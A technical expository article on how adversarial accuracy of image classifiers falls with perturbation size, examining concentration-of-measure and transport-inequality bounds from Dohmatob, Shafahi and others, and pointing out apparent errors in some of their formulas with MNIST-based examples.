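# The fall of adversarial accuracy at a critical perturbation size: concentration bounds and their tests on MNIST

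## Adversarial accuracy and concentration of measure

Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one by at most ε, the perturbation size. At ε = 0, it equals ordinary accuracy. It cannot rise as ε grows, because a stronger attacker has every option that a weaker one had. It is less obvious whether accuracy falls gradually or stays high until ε nears some critical size and then drops sharply.

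Two theoretical papers argued that adversarial accuracy collapses as perturbations grow. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proved limits on the robustness of any classifier for certain kinds of data, and reported a sudden drop in accuracy in networks that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images). *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2019) extended such limits to every class of data that satisfies a transport inequality, and reported a slow decline followed by a fast one in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Both papers use the term "phase transition", which in physics means an abrupt change in a system as some quantity passes a critical value, though a steep curve alone does not meet the strict definition. Both also connect the pattern with concentration of measure, a geometric property of many high-dimensional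 distributions.

MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits, each labelled with one of ten classes. Its images are grey and 28 pixels on a side, so each input is a list of 784 brightness values, usually scaled from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 3,072 values per image. The number of values in an input is its input dimension, d.

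### The size of a change

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. Suppose an attacker brightens each pixel in a 7 by 7 patch of an MNIST image by 0.1. The ℓ∞ norm of this change is the largest change to any one pixel, which is 0.1. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 49 × 0.1 = 4.9. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(49 × 0.1²) = 0.7. If the attacker brightens all 784 pixels by 0.1, the ℓ∞ norm is still 0.1, but the ℓ2 norm rises to 2.8 and the ℓ1 norm to 78.4.

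The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is at most its ℓ2 norm, which is at most its ℓ1 norm. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that, at the same ε, an attacker therefore has the most freedom under an ℓ∞ limit, so adversarial accuracy is no higher under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2 or ℓ1. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) report in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that researchers usually test MNIST at an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 or 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. They found no stated reason for these values.

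### The accuracy curve as a distribution of distances

For a single class, such as the sevens, the error set contains every point of the input space that the classifier labels as something other than 7, whether or not a real image falls there. The clean error is the probability that an unaltered seven lies in the error set. An attacker with perturbation size ε succeeds against a given seven exactly when the error set has a point within distance ε of it.

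Now enlarge the error set by adding every point within distance ε of it. The result is its ε-expansion, and the sevens that survive the attack are those outside it. Writing D for the distance from a random seven to the error set, and P for probability over the sevens,

adversarial accuracy at ε = 1 − P(ε-expansion of the error set) = 1 − P(D ≤ ε).

The last term, as a function of ε, is the cumulative distribution of D. So the accuracy curve, adversarial accuracy plotted against ε, is one minus the cumulative distribution of the inputs' distances to the error set. The curve for the whole test set is the average of the ten class curves, weighted by class frequency. Göpfert and colleagues plot error instead of accuracy against ε and call the result a "robustness curve".

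This identity implies that the curve starts at one minus the clean error, since misclassified inputs are at distance zero. Its drop between any two values of ε is the share of inputs whose distances lie between them, so the curve falls steeply exactly where many inputs have nearly equal distances. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% at ε = 0.10 to 10% at ε = 0.12, then 80% of inputs have their nearest error between 0.10 and 0.12 away.

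How steeply adversarial accuracy falls may depend on the norm, because the norm determines the distances from the data points to the decision boundary. Göpfert and colleagues give an example in the plane where the boundary is a parabola and every data point is at ℓ2 distance exactly 1 from it, so accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations drops all at once at ε = 1. The points lie at varying distances from the parabola in ℓ1 or ℓ∞, and accuracy falls in steps.

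Nearly equal distances can also have causes unrelated to high-dimensional geometry. Risse and colleagues found that the slope of the curve for an MNIST network trained to be robust up to an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.1 changed at about 0.1. They suspect overfitting, in which training moves the decision boundary just past the size used in training. Because training can produce such a bend, a steep curve alone is weak evidence for concentration.

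In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimated the distance from each image to the nearest one that the network labels differently, for 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks. They used a verifier, a program that can prove that no change up to a given size alters the label, and searched a grid of ℓ∞ sizes from 0.001 to 0.399 for the largest at which the proof succeeded. For 11 of the 12 networks, the results were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance follows a bell curve. With at most a hundred images per network and data set, however, the statistical test could easily miss moderate departures from this distribution. A log-normal distribution has a long upper tail, so a minority of digits withstand much larger changes than the typical one.

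Two of these networks also illustrate how little can be learned from a single point on the curve. Bosman and colleagues exclude images that a network misclassifies without any perturbation, so every curve starts at 100%. On training images, the first network's accuracy fell from 100% at ε = 0.012 to 49% at ε = 0.04, while the second's fell from 93% to 66%. The second network lost about a quarter of its images as ε more than tripled, which is closer to a gradual decline than a collapse. Yet of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues reviewed from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at only one perturbation size, which is not enough to tell a gradual decline from a collapse.

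Exact distances are rare in the literature because they take a lot of computation to find. As *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, proving that an image keeps its label under every change within the limit is computationally intractable in general, so most published figures come from attacks. An attack can miss a harmful change, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true accuracy.

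### Concentration on a sphere

Concentration of measure is one possible explanation for why the distances to an error set are nearly equal, even when nobody designed the classifier to make them so. A distribution has this property when slightly expanding any set of non-negligible probability makes it cover almost all the probability. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of how data affect robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) therefore treat concentration as a property of the data, not of the classifier.

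The standard illustration is the unit sphere in d dimensions, the set of all points at distance 1 from the origin, with data spread evenly over it. Cut the sphere into two halves and expand one half by ε, measuring distance along the surface. Shafahi and colleagues quote a classical bound for the part left uncovered: its share of the sphere is at most

√(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

The opposite pole is the farthest point from the half-sphere, at a distance of π/2 ≈ 1.57. An expansion of 0.1 covers about a sixteenth of that distance.

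| ε | Exact share left, d = 3 | Bound, d = 3 | Bound, d = 100 | Bound, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.0125 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.087 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.0073 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴³ |

On the sphere in three dimensions, the bound is nearly useless, since the uncovered part can never exceed one half anyway. In 784 dimensions, the dimension of an MNIST image, a step of 0.1 reaches all but 1.25% of the sphere. A point on the sphere has d coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d, which is 0.58 for d = 3, 0.1 for d = 100 and 0.036 for d = 784. The distance from a point to the half-sphere depends on only one coordinate. When d is large, that coordinate is almost always tiny, so nearly every point lies close to the boundary of the half-sphere.

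The argument also extends to error sets much smaller than a half-sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, any set that covers at least half the sphere expands at least as fast as a half-sphere does. Suppose a classifier in 784 dimensions errs on slightly more than 1.25% of the sphere. Expanding the error set by 0.1 must bring it to at least half the sphere. Otherwise, the points outside the expansion would cover more than half, and at least 98.75% of the sphere would lie within 0.1 of them. The error set lies farther away than that, so it would have to fit in the remaining 1.25%, which is too small. Expanding by another 0.1 then brings the set from at least half the sphere to at least 98.75%. Adversarial accuracy therefore starts just below 98.75%, is at most 50% at ε = 0.1, and is at most 1.25% at ε = 0.2. These bounds hold for any network with this error rate, because the argument does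 not depend on the shape of the error set.

Whether this fall counts as a collapse depends on what its width is compared with. Adversarial accuracy is highest if the classifier's errors form a single round cap, the shape of a given size that expands most slowly. For a cap covering 1.25% of the sphere, accuracy is about 90% at ε = 0.034, 50% at 0.080 and 10% at 0.126. The transition width, meaning the range of ε over which accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, is about 0.09. This is small compared with the distance of 1.57 from equator to pole, but slightly larger than the half-accuracy size of 0.080, the ε at which accuracy passes 50%. Concentration makes accuracy fall at a small ε, but in this example the fall is gradual, with no long range of high accuracy before a sudden drop.

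Handwritten digits are not spread evenly over a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues allow for uneven classes by multiplying the bound by the ratio of the class's peak density to the uniform density. Neighbouring pixels in MNIST are strongly correlated and the images crowd into a small part of the space, so a factor of this kind may be enormous for real digits. At d = 784 and ε = 0.2, a factor of ten million would be enough to cancel the guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues also call such crowded data "concentrated", but this crowding weakens the guarantee and is different from the concentration of measure on which the guarantee depends.

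### Chance and zero

Adversarial accuracy on MNIST can fall to zero. An input counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under every permitted change, so an attacker who knows the true label needs only one change that produces any of the nine wrong labels. Dohmatob describes the MNIST network's accuracy as eventually falling to "chance level", which could be misread as a floor of 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten equally common digits.

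*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives both numbers, 10% and 0%, for different perturbation sizes. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give that grey image some label, say 8, and is then wrong for every digit other than an eight. Its accuracy can therefore be at most about 10%, which is chance. With no limit on the change, the attacker can replace an eight with an image that the classifier takes for a three, and accuracy is 0%. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ size of 1 imposes no limit.

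Networks can drop below chance at perturbations far too small to turn a photograph grey. Risse and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had standard training and measured an adversarial accuracy of 40% at an ℓ∞ size of 1/255, 1% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255.

Among classifiers that give each input one fixed label, only a constant one stays at chance accuracy for every ε. A classifier that answers "8" to everything is right about the eights and wrong about the other digits, and no attacker can change that. Its error set is empty for the eights, so they are infinitely far from an error, while all other digits are at distance zero. The accuracy of any other classifier must fall to 0% once ε is large enough. If its measured curve levels off at 10%, either the plot stops too soon or the attack is failing to find errors that exist.

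## Predicting the accuracy curve from a concentration bound

Dohmatob replaces the uniform sphere with a transport inequality that holds for many distributions and has a single constant, the noise level σ. Given σ and the clean error, one can compute an upper limit on adversarial accuracy at every perturbation size. The result applies to each class separately. Perturbation size is measured by Euclidean (ℓ2) distance in flat space and, for data on a curved surface, by geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along the surface.

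### Talagrand's transport inequality

Let μ be the distribution of one class, say the sevens, and let ν be any other distribution on the same space. The condition relates two ways of measuring how much ν differs from μ.

One is a transport cost. If ν and μ are heaps of sand of equal weight, a transport plan assigns each grain of ν a destination so that the moved grains form μ. The Wasserstein 2-distance, W2(ν, μ), is the root-mean-square distance that the grains travel under the best plan. The other is relative entropy,

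KL(ν‖μ) = ∫ log(dν/dμ) dν,

which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, averaged over points drawn from ν. It is zero if ν equals μ, and large if ν puts much of its weight where μ has little. (Dohmatob's printed formula averages over μ instead. That is a slip, and the proof uses the form above.)

The class satisfies Talagrand's inequality T2(σ²) if, for every ν,

W2(ν, μ) ≤ σ√(2 KL(ν‖μ)).

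This condition means that any distribution with small relative entropy to the class is also within a small transport distance of it, and σ sets the scale of that distance. Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, write the same condition with a constant C = 2σ², so a value of C from the mathematical literature must be halved to give σ².

Suppose μ is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, and ν is a copy shifted by a distance m. Every point moves by m, so W2 = m. The relative entropy is m²/(2σ²), so the right-hand side is also m. Since the two sides are equal, the constant cannot be smaller for a Gaussian.

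Let ν be the distribution of the misclassified sevens, and suppose they make up 2% of the class. On these images, the density of ν is 50 times that of μ, so the relative entropy is log 50 ≈ 3.91 (using natural logarithms). T2 then implies that some plan turns the misclassified sevens into the whole class with a root-mean-square move of at most σ√(2 × 3.91) ≈ 2.80σ. This distance is also the threshold in Dohmatob's theorem.

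### Marton's blow-up lemma

Katalin Marton discovered the link between transport inequalities and concentration of measure in 1986, while working on information theory. According to Gozlan and Léonard, analysts and probabilists did not learn of it for ten years. For any set B of positive probability, the lemma gives an upper bound on the probability outside the ε-expansion of B.

Let R be the part outside. If R has probability zero, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let μ_B and μ_R be the distribution μ restricted to B and R, respectively, each rescaled to a total of 1.

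1. On B, the density of μ_B is 1/μ(B) times the density of μ. Hence KL(μ_B‖μ) = log(1/μ(B)), and in the same way KL(μ_R‖μ) = log(1/μ(R)).
2. Every point of R is more than ε away from every point of B. Any plan that carries μ_B to μ_R therefore moves every grain by more than ε, so W2(μ_B, μ_R) ≥ ε.
3. A detour through μ cannot be shorter than the direct route: ε ≤ W2(μ_B, μ) + W2(μ, μ_R).
4. T2 limits both terms on the right: ε ≤ σ√(2 log(1/μ(B))) + σ√(2 log(1/μ(R))).
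5. Write ε₀ for σ√(2 log(1/μ(B))). If ε ≥ ε₀, subtracting ε₀ from both sides, squaring and rearranging leads to μ(R) ≤ exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/(2σ²)).

The threshold comes from the condition ε ≥ ε₀ in the last step. For smaller ε, the inequality in step 4 holds even if R contains nearly the whole class, so the argument does not limit the size of R.

The proof needs only T1, a weaker inequality than T2 that uses the average distance travelled instead of the root mean square. Gozlan and Léonard carry out Marton's argument with T1. T2 gives a better bound when an input consists of many independent parts. Suppose that an image has 784 independent pixels and each satisfies the inequality with noise level σ. From T1 alone, the noise level of the whole image could be as large as √784 × σ = 28σ. Under T2 it remains σ in Euclidean distance, however many pixels there are. Real pixels are far from independent,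 but this property is why T2 is the natural condition for high-dimensional data.

### Dohmatob's theorem

To reach a statement about classifiers, take B to be the error set of the class. Its probability μ(B) is the clean error, err, and the probability outside its ε-expansion is the adversarial accuracy at ε. The lemma becomes:

if ε ≥ ε₀ = σ√(2 log(1/err)), then adversarial accuracy at ε ≤ exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/(2σ²)).

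Accuracy also never exceeds its clean value of 1 − err, so the upper bound is the smaller of 1 − err and the exponential. At ε = 2ε₀, the exponential equals exp(−ε₀²/(2σ²)), which is err. A classifier that gets 98% of clean sevens right therefore gets at most 2% right when the attacker can use perturbations up to twice the threshold size.

The threshold rises slowly as a classifier improves. It is 2.80σ at a clean error of 2%, 3.53σ at 0.2%, and 4.13σ at 0.02%. At zero error it is infinite, which is a practical difficulty because a network may well label every seven in a test set correctly. Its true error on sevens is probably not zero, but the theorem requires a lower bound on that error, and a clean test set gives only an upper bound.

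The same calculation shows that the average distance from a seven to the error set is at most ε₀ + σ√(π/2), or 4.05σ for a clean error of 2%. Dohmatob's formal statement of this result omits a factor of 2 under the root in ε₀, which makes the printed limit false for a Gaussian class when the clean error is as small as one in a billion.

The bound extends easily to several other cases. The proof does not use the shape of B, so B can also be the region the classifier labels as one particular wrong digit. If the classifier labels 0.1% of clean sevens as threes, the threshold for attacks that aim to turn sevens into threes is 3.72σ. The limit also holds against an adversary who may move inputs by ε on average rather than by at most ε each, since this adversary has more freedom. For data on a curved surface, it holds for Euclidean attacks as well as geodesic ones, because the straight line between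 two points is never longer than a path along the surface. A corollary covers ℓ∞ and the other norms.

### Which data satisfy the condition

Dohmatob lists several families of distributions that satisfy T2, each with its own value of σ:

- Gaussian classes in flat space, where σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction.
- Classes with a density proportional to exp(−v), where the second derivative of v is at least 1/σ² in every direction. On a curved surface, the Ricci curvature (a measure of how strongly neighbouring shortest paths bend towards each other) is added to the second derivative.
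- Uniform distributions on closed surfaces with positive Ricci curvature. If the curvature is at least κ everywhere, then σ = 1/√κ. For the unit sphere in 784 dimensions, σ is about 0.036.
- The output of any map that stretches distances by a factor of at most L (a Lipschitz map), when the input satisfies T2(σ²). The noise level of the output is Lσ.

The last family matters most for images, because a neural network that generates images from Gaussian noise is a Lipschitz map. The family also contains the uniform distribution on the cube of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. For this distribution, σ is at most 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, regardless of the number of pixels.

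Dohmatob calls the second family "log-concave", but the usual meaning of that word requires only that the second derivative of v is never negative, which is not enough to guarantee T2. For example, the two-sided exponential distribution, with density ½exp(−|x|), is log-concave in the usual sense but does not satisfy T2 for any σ, because by the blow-up lemma its tails would have to shrink as fast as those of a Gaussian. If a density in the second family is multiplied by a factor whose largest value is ten times its smallest, the result still satisfies T2, with σ at most ten times larger.

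A class that splits into separate clusters has a large noise level σ. Suppose that half of the sevens have a crossbar, half do not, and a gap of width g separates the two groups. Expanding one group by slightly less than g does not reach the other, so half of the class stays outside the expansion. By the blow-up lemma, this is possible only if σ is at least about 0.42g. The noise level can therefore be much larger than the variation among sevens of one style, and the threshold rises in proportion to it.

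Dohmatob does not prove that handwritten digits belong to any of these families, but treats the shape of the accuracy curve on MNIST as a sign that the theorem may apply beyond them. This difficulty is common in this kind of theory. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin acknowledge a gap between rigorous results and practical computation, and expect future theorems to use assumptions that are more realistic and easier to verify.

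### A class with 2% clean error

For a Gaussian class there is a sharper tool than T2. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, build on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, by which a half-space (all points on one side of a flat boundary) expands more slowly than any other set of the same probability. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. Then, for any classifier,

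adversarial accuracy at ε ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − err) − ε/σ).

A linear classifier attains this limit if its error set is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of greatest spread. The formula then gives its accuracy at every ε, and no classifier with the same clean error does better at any ε.

With a clean error of 2%, Φ⁻¹(0.98) is 2.05 and the two limits compare as follows.

| ε | Exact Gaussian bound | Transport bound |
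|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 1σ | 85% | 98% |
| 2.05σ | 50% | 98% |
| 2.80σ (transport threshold) | 23% | 98% |
| 4σ | 2.6% | 48.5% |
| 5σ | 0.16% | 8.8% |
| 5.59σ (twice the threshold) | 0.02% | 2% |

Both columns give correct upper limits for the same data and the same clean error, but the transport bound is much weaker. It falls below the clean accuracy of 98% only at about 3.00σ, and it reaches 50% at 3.97σ, nearly twice the true half-accuracy size of 2.05σ. Most of the loss comes from step 2 of the proof, which counts each grain as moving only ε. When the gap between the error set and the surviving half of the class is 2.05σ, the grains travel about 3.2σ, because most of them neither start nor end at the edge of the gap.

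The linear classifier's accuracy falls smoothly, and fastest at 2.05σ. By 2.80σ, where the transport bound begins to apply, it has already lost three quarters of its initial value. The long flat stretch in the right-hand column reflects a lack of information about accuracy, not robustness. The threshold σ√(2 log(1/err)) is therefore the perturbation size at which this bound starts to limit accuracy, and accuracy need not change its behaviour there. A measured curve that stays high and then drops may resemble the transport bound, but the resemblance alone is poor evidence for the theory, since the best possible curve for a Gaussian class with 2% error has a different shape.

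The sphere is a useful check on this conclusion because its concentration is known in detail. In 784 dimensions, with a clean error of 1.25%, the transport threshold is 0.106. Even if the error set is a round cap, accuracy at that distance is less than a quarter.

Dohmatob's paper obscures the difference between the two limits by writing

σ√(2 log(1/err)) ≈ σΦ⁻¹(1 − err).

The paper calls this approximation "very crude". The left side is 67% larger than the right at a clean error of 10%, 36% larger at 2%, and still 11% larger at one in a million. The ratio approaches 1 only as the error goes to zero. More importantly, the two expressions mark different points on the curve. For a Gaussian class, the right side is the perturbation size at which the best classifier's accuracy falls to half, whereas the left side is the size up to which the transport bound is trivial. Anyone who expects the decline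 to start at the 2.05σ computed from the right side will look at too large a perturbation, because half of the accuracy may already be gone there.

The exact Gaussian bound also extends beyond Gaussian classes. If a map that stretches distances by at most L produces the class from a Gaussian, then moving a point by ε/L in the Gaussian space moves its image by at most ε, so the same formula holds with Lσ in place of σ. For the uniform distribution on the cube and a clean error of 2%, this formula shows that accuracy is at most 50% at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.82, while the transport threshold is 1.12. The exact formula is preferable to the transport bound when the data can be written as such an image of a Gaussian.

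### A bound from the spread of the class

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem concerns images in the cube [0, 1]^d and depends on how widely the class is spread through that cube. It requires neither a noise level nor the clean error. They measure the spread by U, the largest value of the class's probability density. Since the cube has volume 1, a class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and a class spread evenly over a thousandth of it has U = 1,000.

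The theorem covers any class whose label the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube's volume. At most one class can exceed half, so at least nine of the ten digits qualify. For each of these, the error set fills at least half of the cube. Most of that volume consists of images that look like noise and that nobody would normally submit, but an attacker can use them. The theorem depends on the error set's volume, not on how often real images of the class fall into it, so the clean error plays no role.

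The next step is to expand the error set, which is easier in Gaussian space. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector produces a point spread evenly over the cube, and this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π) ≈ 2.51. An ε-expansion in the cube therefore captures at least as much as an expansion by 2.51ε in Gaussian space. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the volume that remains outside is at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε). A region of volume V holds at most a share U × V of the class, so for ℓ2 perturbations

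adversarial accuracy at ε ≤ U(1 − Φ(√(2π)ε)).

Shafahi and colleagues simplify the right-hand side to U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε), but the exponent is a slip and should be −πε². The standard estimate for the tail of a normal distribution gives U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε), and their own theorem on the existence of at least one vulnerable image has the same exponent. The printed formula is false, for example, for the half of the 784-dimensional cube in which the mean brightness is at most 0.5. About 1.8 × 10⁻¹² of the cube lies more than 2 away from that half, but the printed formula with U = 1 gives an upper bound of less than 1.0 × 10⁻¹².

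When U is large, both versions exceed 1 for small ε and are therefore trivial there. The bound threshold is the ε at which the formula falls below 1.

| U | Threshold, printed formula | Threshold, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.81 | 2.54 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 6.01 | 8.49 |
| 2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶ | 9.26 | 13.10 |

The threshold grows only as the square root of log U, so for large U the mistake makes it too small by a factor of about √2. A class with a smaller share of the cube has a lower threshold. With ten labels, at least one class has at most a tenth of the volume, and its threshold is about 0.5 lower.

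Values of U as large as those in the table arise easily in high dimensions. A class spread evenly over half the range of each of 784 pixels has U = 2⁷⁸⁴ and a threshold of 13.10. The uniform grey image, which an attacker can reach from any digit with an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.5, gives a much simpler limit that is nearly as good. It lies within an ℓ2 distance of ½√784 = 14 of every image, so at ε = 14 the accuracy is zero for all classes but one. Once U exceeds about 10²⁶⁹, an average factor of only 2.2 per pixel, the cube theorem does not improve on this limit.

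For real digits, U is infinite. If a corner pixel is black in every image of a seven, the class has no width in that direction, so its density has no upper limit. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class a positive volume, and then attacking the noisy images. U is then finite but still large. With noise of up to 0.1, each pixel that is always black contributes a factor of at least 10, so a hundred of them are enough to give U = 10¹⁰⁰ and a threshold of 8.49.

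Another way to escape the bound is to let the classifier answer "don't know", so that it need not assign the noise-like part of the cube to any digit. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker can still push images into the "don't know" region. The classifier gives fewer wrong answers but is no more useful under attack.

For large U the formula falls very steeply past its threshold. At U = 10¹⁰⁰ it drops from 90% to 10% as ε grows by about 0.04. Unlike the fall in the transport bound for a Gaussian class, this one can correspond to a sudden fall in real accuracy. Suppose a class is spread evenly over all 784-pixel images with mean brightness above 0.6, and a classifier's boundary lies at mean brightness 0.5. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, which shift the figures by about 1%, the distance from an image to the boundary is 28 times the amount by which its mean brightness exceeds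 0.5, so it is at least 2.80. In so many dimensions, nearly all of the class has a mean brightness barely above 0.6, so accuracy is 100% up to ε = 2.80 and only about 10% at 2.87. For this class U is about 10²² and the corrected threshold is 3.89, so the theorem correctly implies that accuracy must collapse, but the collapse happens earlier than the theorem predicts. Dohmatob's threshold for the same classifier is infinite, since its clean error is zero.

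### Other proofs of the same kind

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, start from the concentration function, which is the largest share of probability that can remain outside the expansion of a set of probability at least one half. They expand the error set in two steps, as in the argument on the sphere. Their theorem therefore applies to any concentrated space, including those where distance is the number of coordinates that differ, but this generality makes its constants worse. How much worse depends on the estimate of the concentration function. For a Gaussian class with 2% error, the exact function recovers the half-accuracy size of 2.05σ, while the common estimate ½exp(−ε²/(2σ²)) gives 2.54σ, still well below the 3.97σ from T2. They also define an error differently, by comparing the classifier's answer with the true label of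 the altered image. Under this definition, an attacker who redraws a seven as a genuine three has not succeeded if the classifier calls it a three.

Fawzi and colleagues applied the Gaussian inequality to images from a smooth generative model and counted any change in the predicted label as a successful attack. For CIFAR-10, their bound implies that a perturbation of 10% of the typical image norm is enough to change the label of at least a quarter of the images. In tests, an adversarially trained network reached that share at 0.2%, and two networks with standard training reached it at about 0.02%. These perturbations are at least fifty times smaller than the bound's 10%, so the bound cannot explain where the networks' accuracy fell.

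## How the predicted threshold depends on norm and input dimension

Dohmatob's ℓ2 threshold, ε₀ = σ√(2 log(1/err)), does not contain the input dimension d. Most tests on MNIST limit the ℓ∞ norm instead, and a corollary in the same paper extends the theorem to every ℓq norm on flat space. It multiplies the threshold by d^(1/q − 1/2). For ℓ∞, where 1/q is zero, the result is:

if ε ≥ ε₀/√d, then adversarial accuracy at ε ≤ exp(−d(ε − ε₀/√d)²/(2σ²)).

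The corollary is false for ℓ∞ and for every other norm with q above 2. For an MNIST image, where √d = 28, and a clean error of 2%, it would lower the threshold from 2.80σ in ℓ2 to 0.10σ in ℓ∞, and accuracy at 0.20σ would be at most 2%. Dohmatob put the claim most strongly in the slides of a conference talk, *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2019): there is an "inherent vulnerability" to ℓ∞ perturbations of a size proportional to 1/√d, and the result is "largely independent of classifier".

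### The error in the proof

A perturbation of ℓ2 norm 1 has an ℓ∞ norm between 1/√d, if it changes all pixels equally, and 1, if it changes only one. For general q, the limits are:

- for q ≥ 2: ‖x‖q ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/q) ‖x‖q
- for q ≤ 2: ‖x‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖q ≤ d^(1/q − 1/2) ‖x‖₂

Dohmatob's appendix gets the relation between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations backwards. It starts from ‖x‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/q) ‖x‖q, for all q from 1 to ∞, and concludes that expanding the error set by ε in ℓq covers at least as much as expanding it by d^(1/2 − 1/q)ε in ℓ2. The inequality is correct for ℓ∞, but on MNIST it implies that every change with ℓ∞ norm at most ε has ℓ2 norm at most 28ε. An attacker limited to 28ε in ℓ2 can therefore make every change available to an attacker limited to ε in ℓ∞. The ℓ2 attacker can also change a single pixel by 28ε, which the ℓ∞ attacker cannot do.

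The valid relations between the two accuracy curves are

ℓ2 accuracy at √d·ε ≤ ℓ∞ accuracy at ε ≤ ℓ2 accuracy at ε.

The ℓ2 theorem puts an upper bound on the left-hand term, but that term is the smallest of the three, so the middle term can still exceed the bound. These relations hold for any classifier, so they can also convert a measurement in one norm into a range in the other. For example, if a network's half-accuracy size is 1.4 in ℓ2, its half-accuracy size in ℓ∞ is between 0.05 and 1.4. The corollary treats the lowest value in this range, 0.05, as guaranteed.

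For q between 1 and 2, by contrast, the printed inequality is false, as a change to a single pixel shows, but the inclusion required for the proof is true, so the corollary is correct for these norms. For q above 2, the ℓ2 bound applies unchanged, because an ℓq attacker can make every perturbation that an ℓ2 attacker with the same ε can.

| Norm | Threshold in the corollary | Threshold that follows from the ℓ2 theorem | Correct value for d = 784, 2% error |
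|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | √d·ε₀ | √d·ε₀ | 78.3σ |
| ℓ2 | ε₀ | ε₀ | 2.80σ |
| ℓ∞ | ε₀/√d | ε₀ | 2.80σ |

A single formula covers all cases if min(q, 2) replaces q in the exponent. Shafahi and colleagues make this replacement in their theorem for the cube, so their bound does not have the flaw.

Dohmatob does not seem to have published a correction. The slides of a later talk, *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (October 2019), contain the corollary unchanged. In follow-up work, Dohmatob (2020) studied limits that depend on how the classes are distributed rather than on a classifier's clean error.

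### A classifier that reads one coordinate

A counterexample shows that the corollary itself is false. Let the class be a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, so σ = 1, and let the classifier use only the first coordinate. It errs whenever that coordinate exceeds 1.645, which happens for 5% of inputs.

To fool this classifier, an attacker has to raise the first coordinate above 1.645. Changes to the other 783 coordinates have no effect. A change to one coordinate has the same size in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so each input's distance to the error set is the same in all three norms. The adversarial accuracy is therefore Φ(1.645 − ε) in each norm, with no factor of 1/√d.

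At ε = 1, this accuracy is 74.05%. For the corollary, ε₀ = √(2 log 20) = 2.448, and dividing by 28 gives a threshold of 0.087. The exponent is then −392 × (1 − 0.087)² ≈ −326, so the corollary limits accuracy to exp(−326), or about 10⁻¹⁴². The corollary also conflicts with the classifier's accuracy at much smaller perturbations. At ε = 0.175, twice the threshold, it limits accuracy to 5%, but the classifier still gets 93% right.

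For some problems, a classifier that ignores 783 of its 784 inputs is the best one available. If two Gaussian classes differ only in the mean of the first coordinate, which is −1.645 for one and +1.645 for the other, then the sign of that coordinate is the most accurate guide to the class. No single pixel identifies a handwritten digit, so the corollary might still hold for networks that read digits, but showing this would require some property of those networks or of the data in addition to T2.

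### The Gaussian inequality for other norms

The one-coordinate classifier is also the best possible for this class. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to all norms with q ≥ 2 and to Gaussians with any covariance matrix Σ. In terms of accuracy, their theorem is

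adversarial accuracy at ε ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − err) − ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖q).

Here Σ^(1/2) is the matrix that turns a standard Gaussian into one with covariance Σ, and ‖Σ^(1/2)‖q is the largest factor by which it can stretch the ℓq norm of a vector. If the coordinates are independent and all have standard deviation σ, this factor is σ for every q. The limit is then the same as for ℓ2 and does not depend on the input dimension.

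When q ≥ 2, the ordinary inequality applies unchanged to a standard Gaussian, because the ℓq expansion of a set contains its ℓ2 expansion. Any other Gaussian is the image of a standard one under Σ^(1/2), so the inequality then uses ε divided by the largest factor by which this map can stretch distances, measured in ℓq.

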